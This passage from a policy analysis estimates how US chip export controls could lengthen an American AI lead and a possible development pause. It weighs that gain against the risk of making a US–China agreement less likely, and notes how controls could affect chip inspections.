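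Controls lengthen the group's lead by slowing the nearest outsider. Suppose they cut a Chinese developer's research speed by a quarter. A seven-month American lead would grow by three months a year while the Americans worked at full speed. After one such year, a pause could last about 13 months instead of seven. If the controls cut the developer's speed by only a tenth, the pause could last about nine months.

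The objection is that controls make it harder to reach an agreement that would gain far more time. Suppose a deal with China would gain five years. Controls that add three months to the American lead would then lose more time than they gain, on average, if they reduce the chance of a deal by more than five percentage points. If the chance was below 5 percent to begin with, the controls can't lose more time than they gain. Much of the disagreement about controls is therefore about how likely a deal is, and Goldstein and China Focus would give very different estimates.

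Controls could also help bring about a deal, since the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. They would leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to track. But they also push China to make its own chips, which wouldn't appear in the records of Nvidia or TSMC and would be the hardest for foreign inspectors to count.
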